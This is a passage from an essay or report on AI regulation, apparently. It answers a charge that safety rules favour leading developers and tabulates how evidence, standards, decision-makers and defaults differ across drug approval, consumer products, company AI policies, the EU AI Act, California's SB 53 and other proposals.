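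One reply is that the rules would apply to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and would expose them to outside inspection and a possible government veto. Anthropic's policy also asks governments to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance costs. This answers the charge well for start-ups that build products with existing models, but less well for a new company that wants to compete with the leaders, which would need safety staff and evaluators before it had earned much money. Sacks's charge is a reason to keep the companies from choosing their own evaluators or supplying all the evidence. It doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary, since a company can profit from a rule that also protects the public.

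The table compares the arrangements as they stood in early December 2026, along with the two proposals:

| Arrangement | Who produces evidence | Standard | Who judges | If the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug approval | The maker | Substantial evidence of effect, and benefits that outweigh the risks | The Food and Drug Administration | The drug stays off the market |
| Ordinary US consumer products | Mostly the regulator, after reports of harm | A substantial hazard | The regulator, subject to the courts | The product stays on sale |
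| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic, sometimes with outside reviewers | A strong argument, but no promise to meet the industry standard alone | Its chief executive and safety officer, sometimes with the board and trust | It promises to delay only in certain competitive situations |
| OpenAI's rules | OpenAI, with some outside testing | Risks "sufficiently minimized" | Its leaders, with oversight from a board committee | It may stop training or withhold release |
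| EU AI Act and code of practice | The developer | Acceptable risk, within limits the developer sets | The developer first, then the Commission | A developer that signed the code should not proceed, but the Commission needs a serious concern to require it to reduce the risk |
| US executive order in practice | The developer, by giving access | Not public | Federal officials | Not public, though officials have held models back |
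| California's SB 53 | The developer | Its own published plan | The developer, with the state enforcing the plan | The developer can release the model if its plan allows |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Whoever wants to lift the ban | Broad scientific consensus and strong public support | Scientists and the public, by no stated procedure | The ban continues |
| Amodei's plan | The developer and outside evaluators | Not settled | The government | Work waits for a limited time, then depends on the terms of the government's power to block it |
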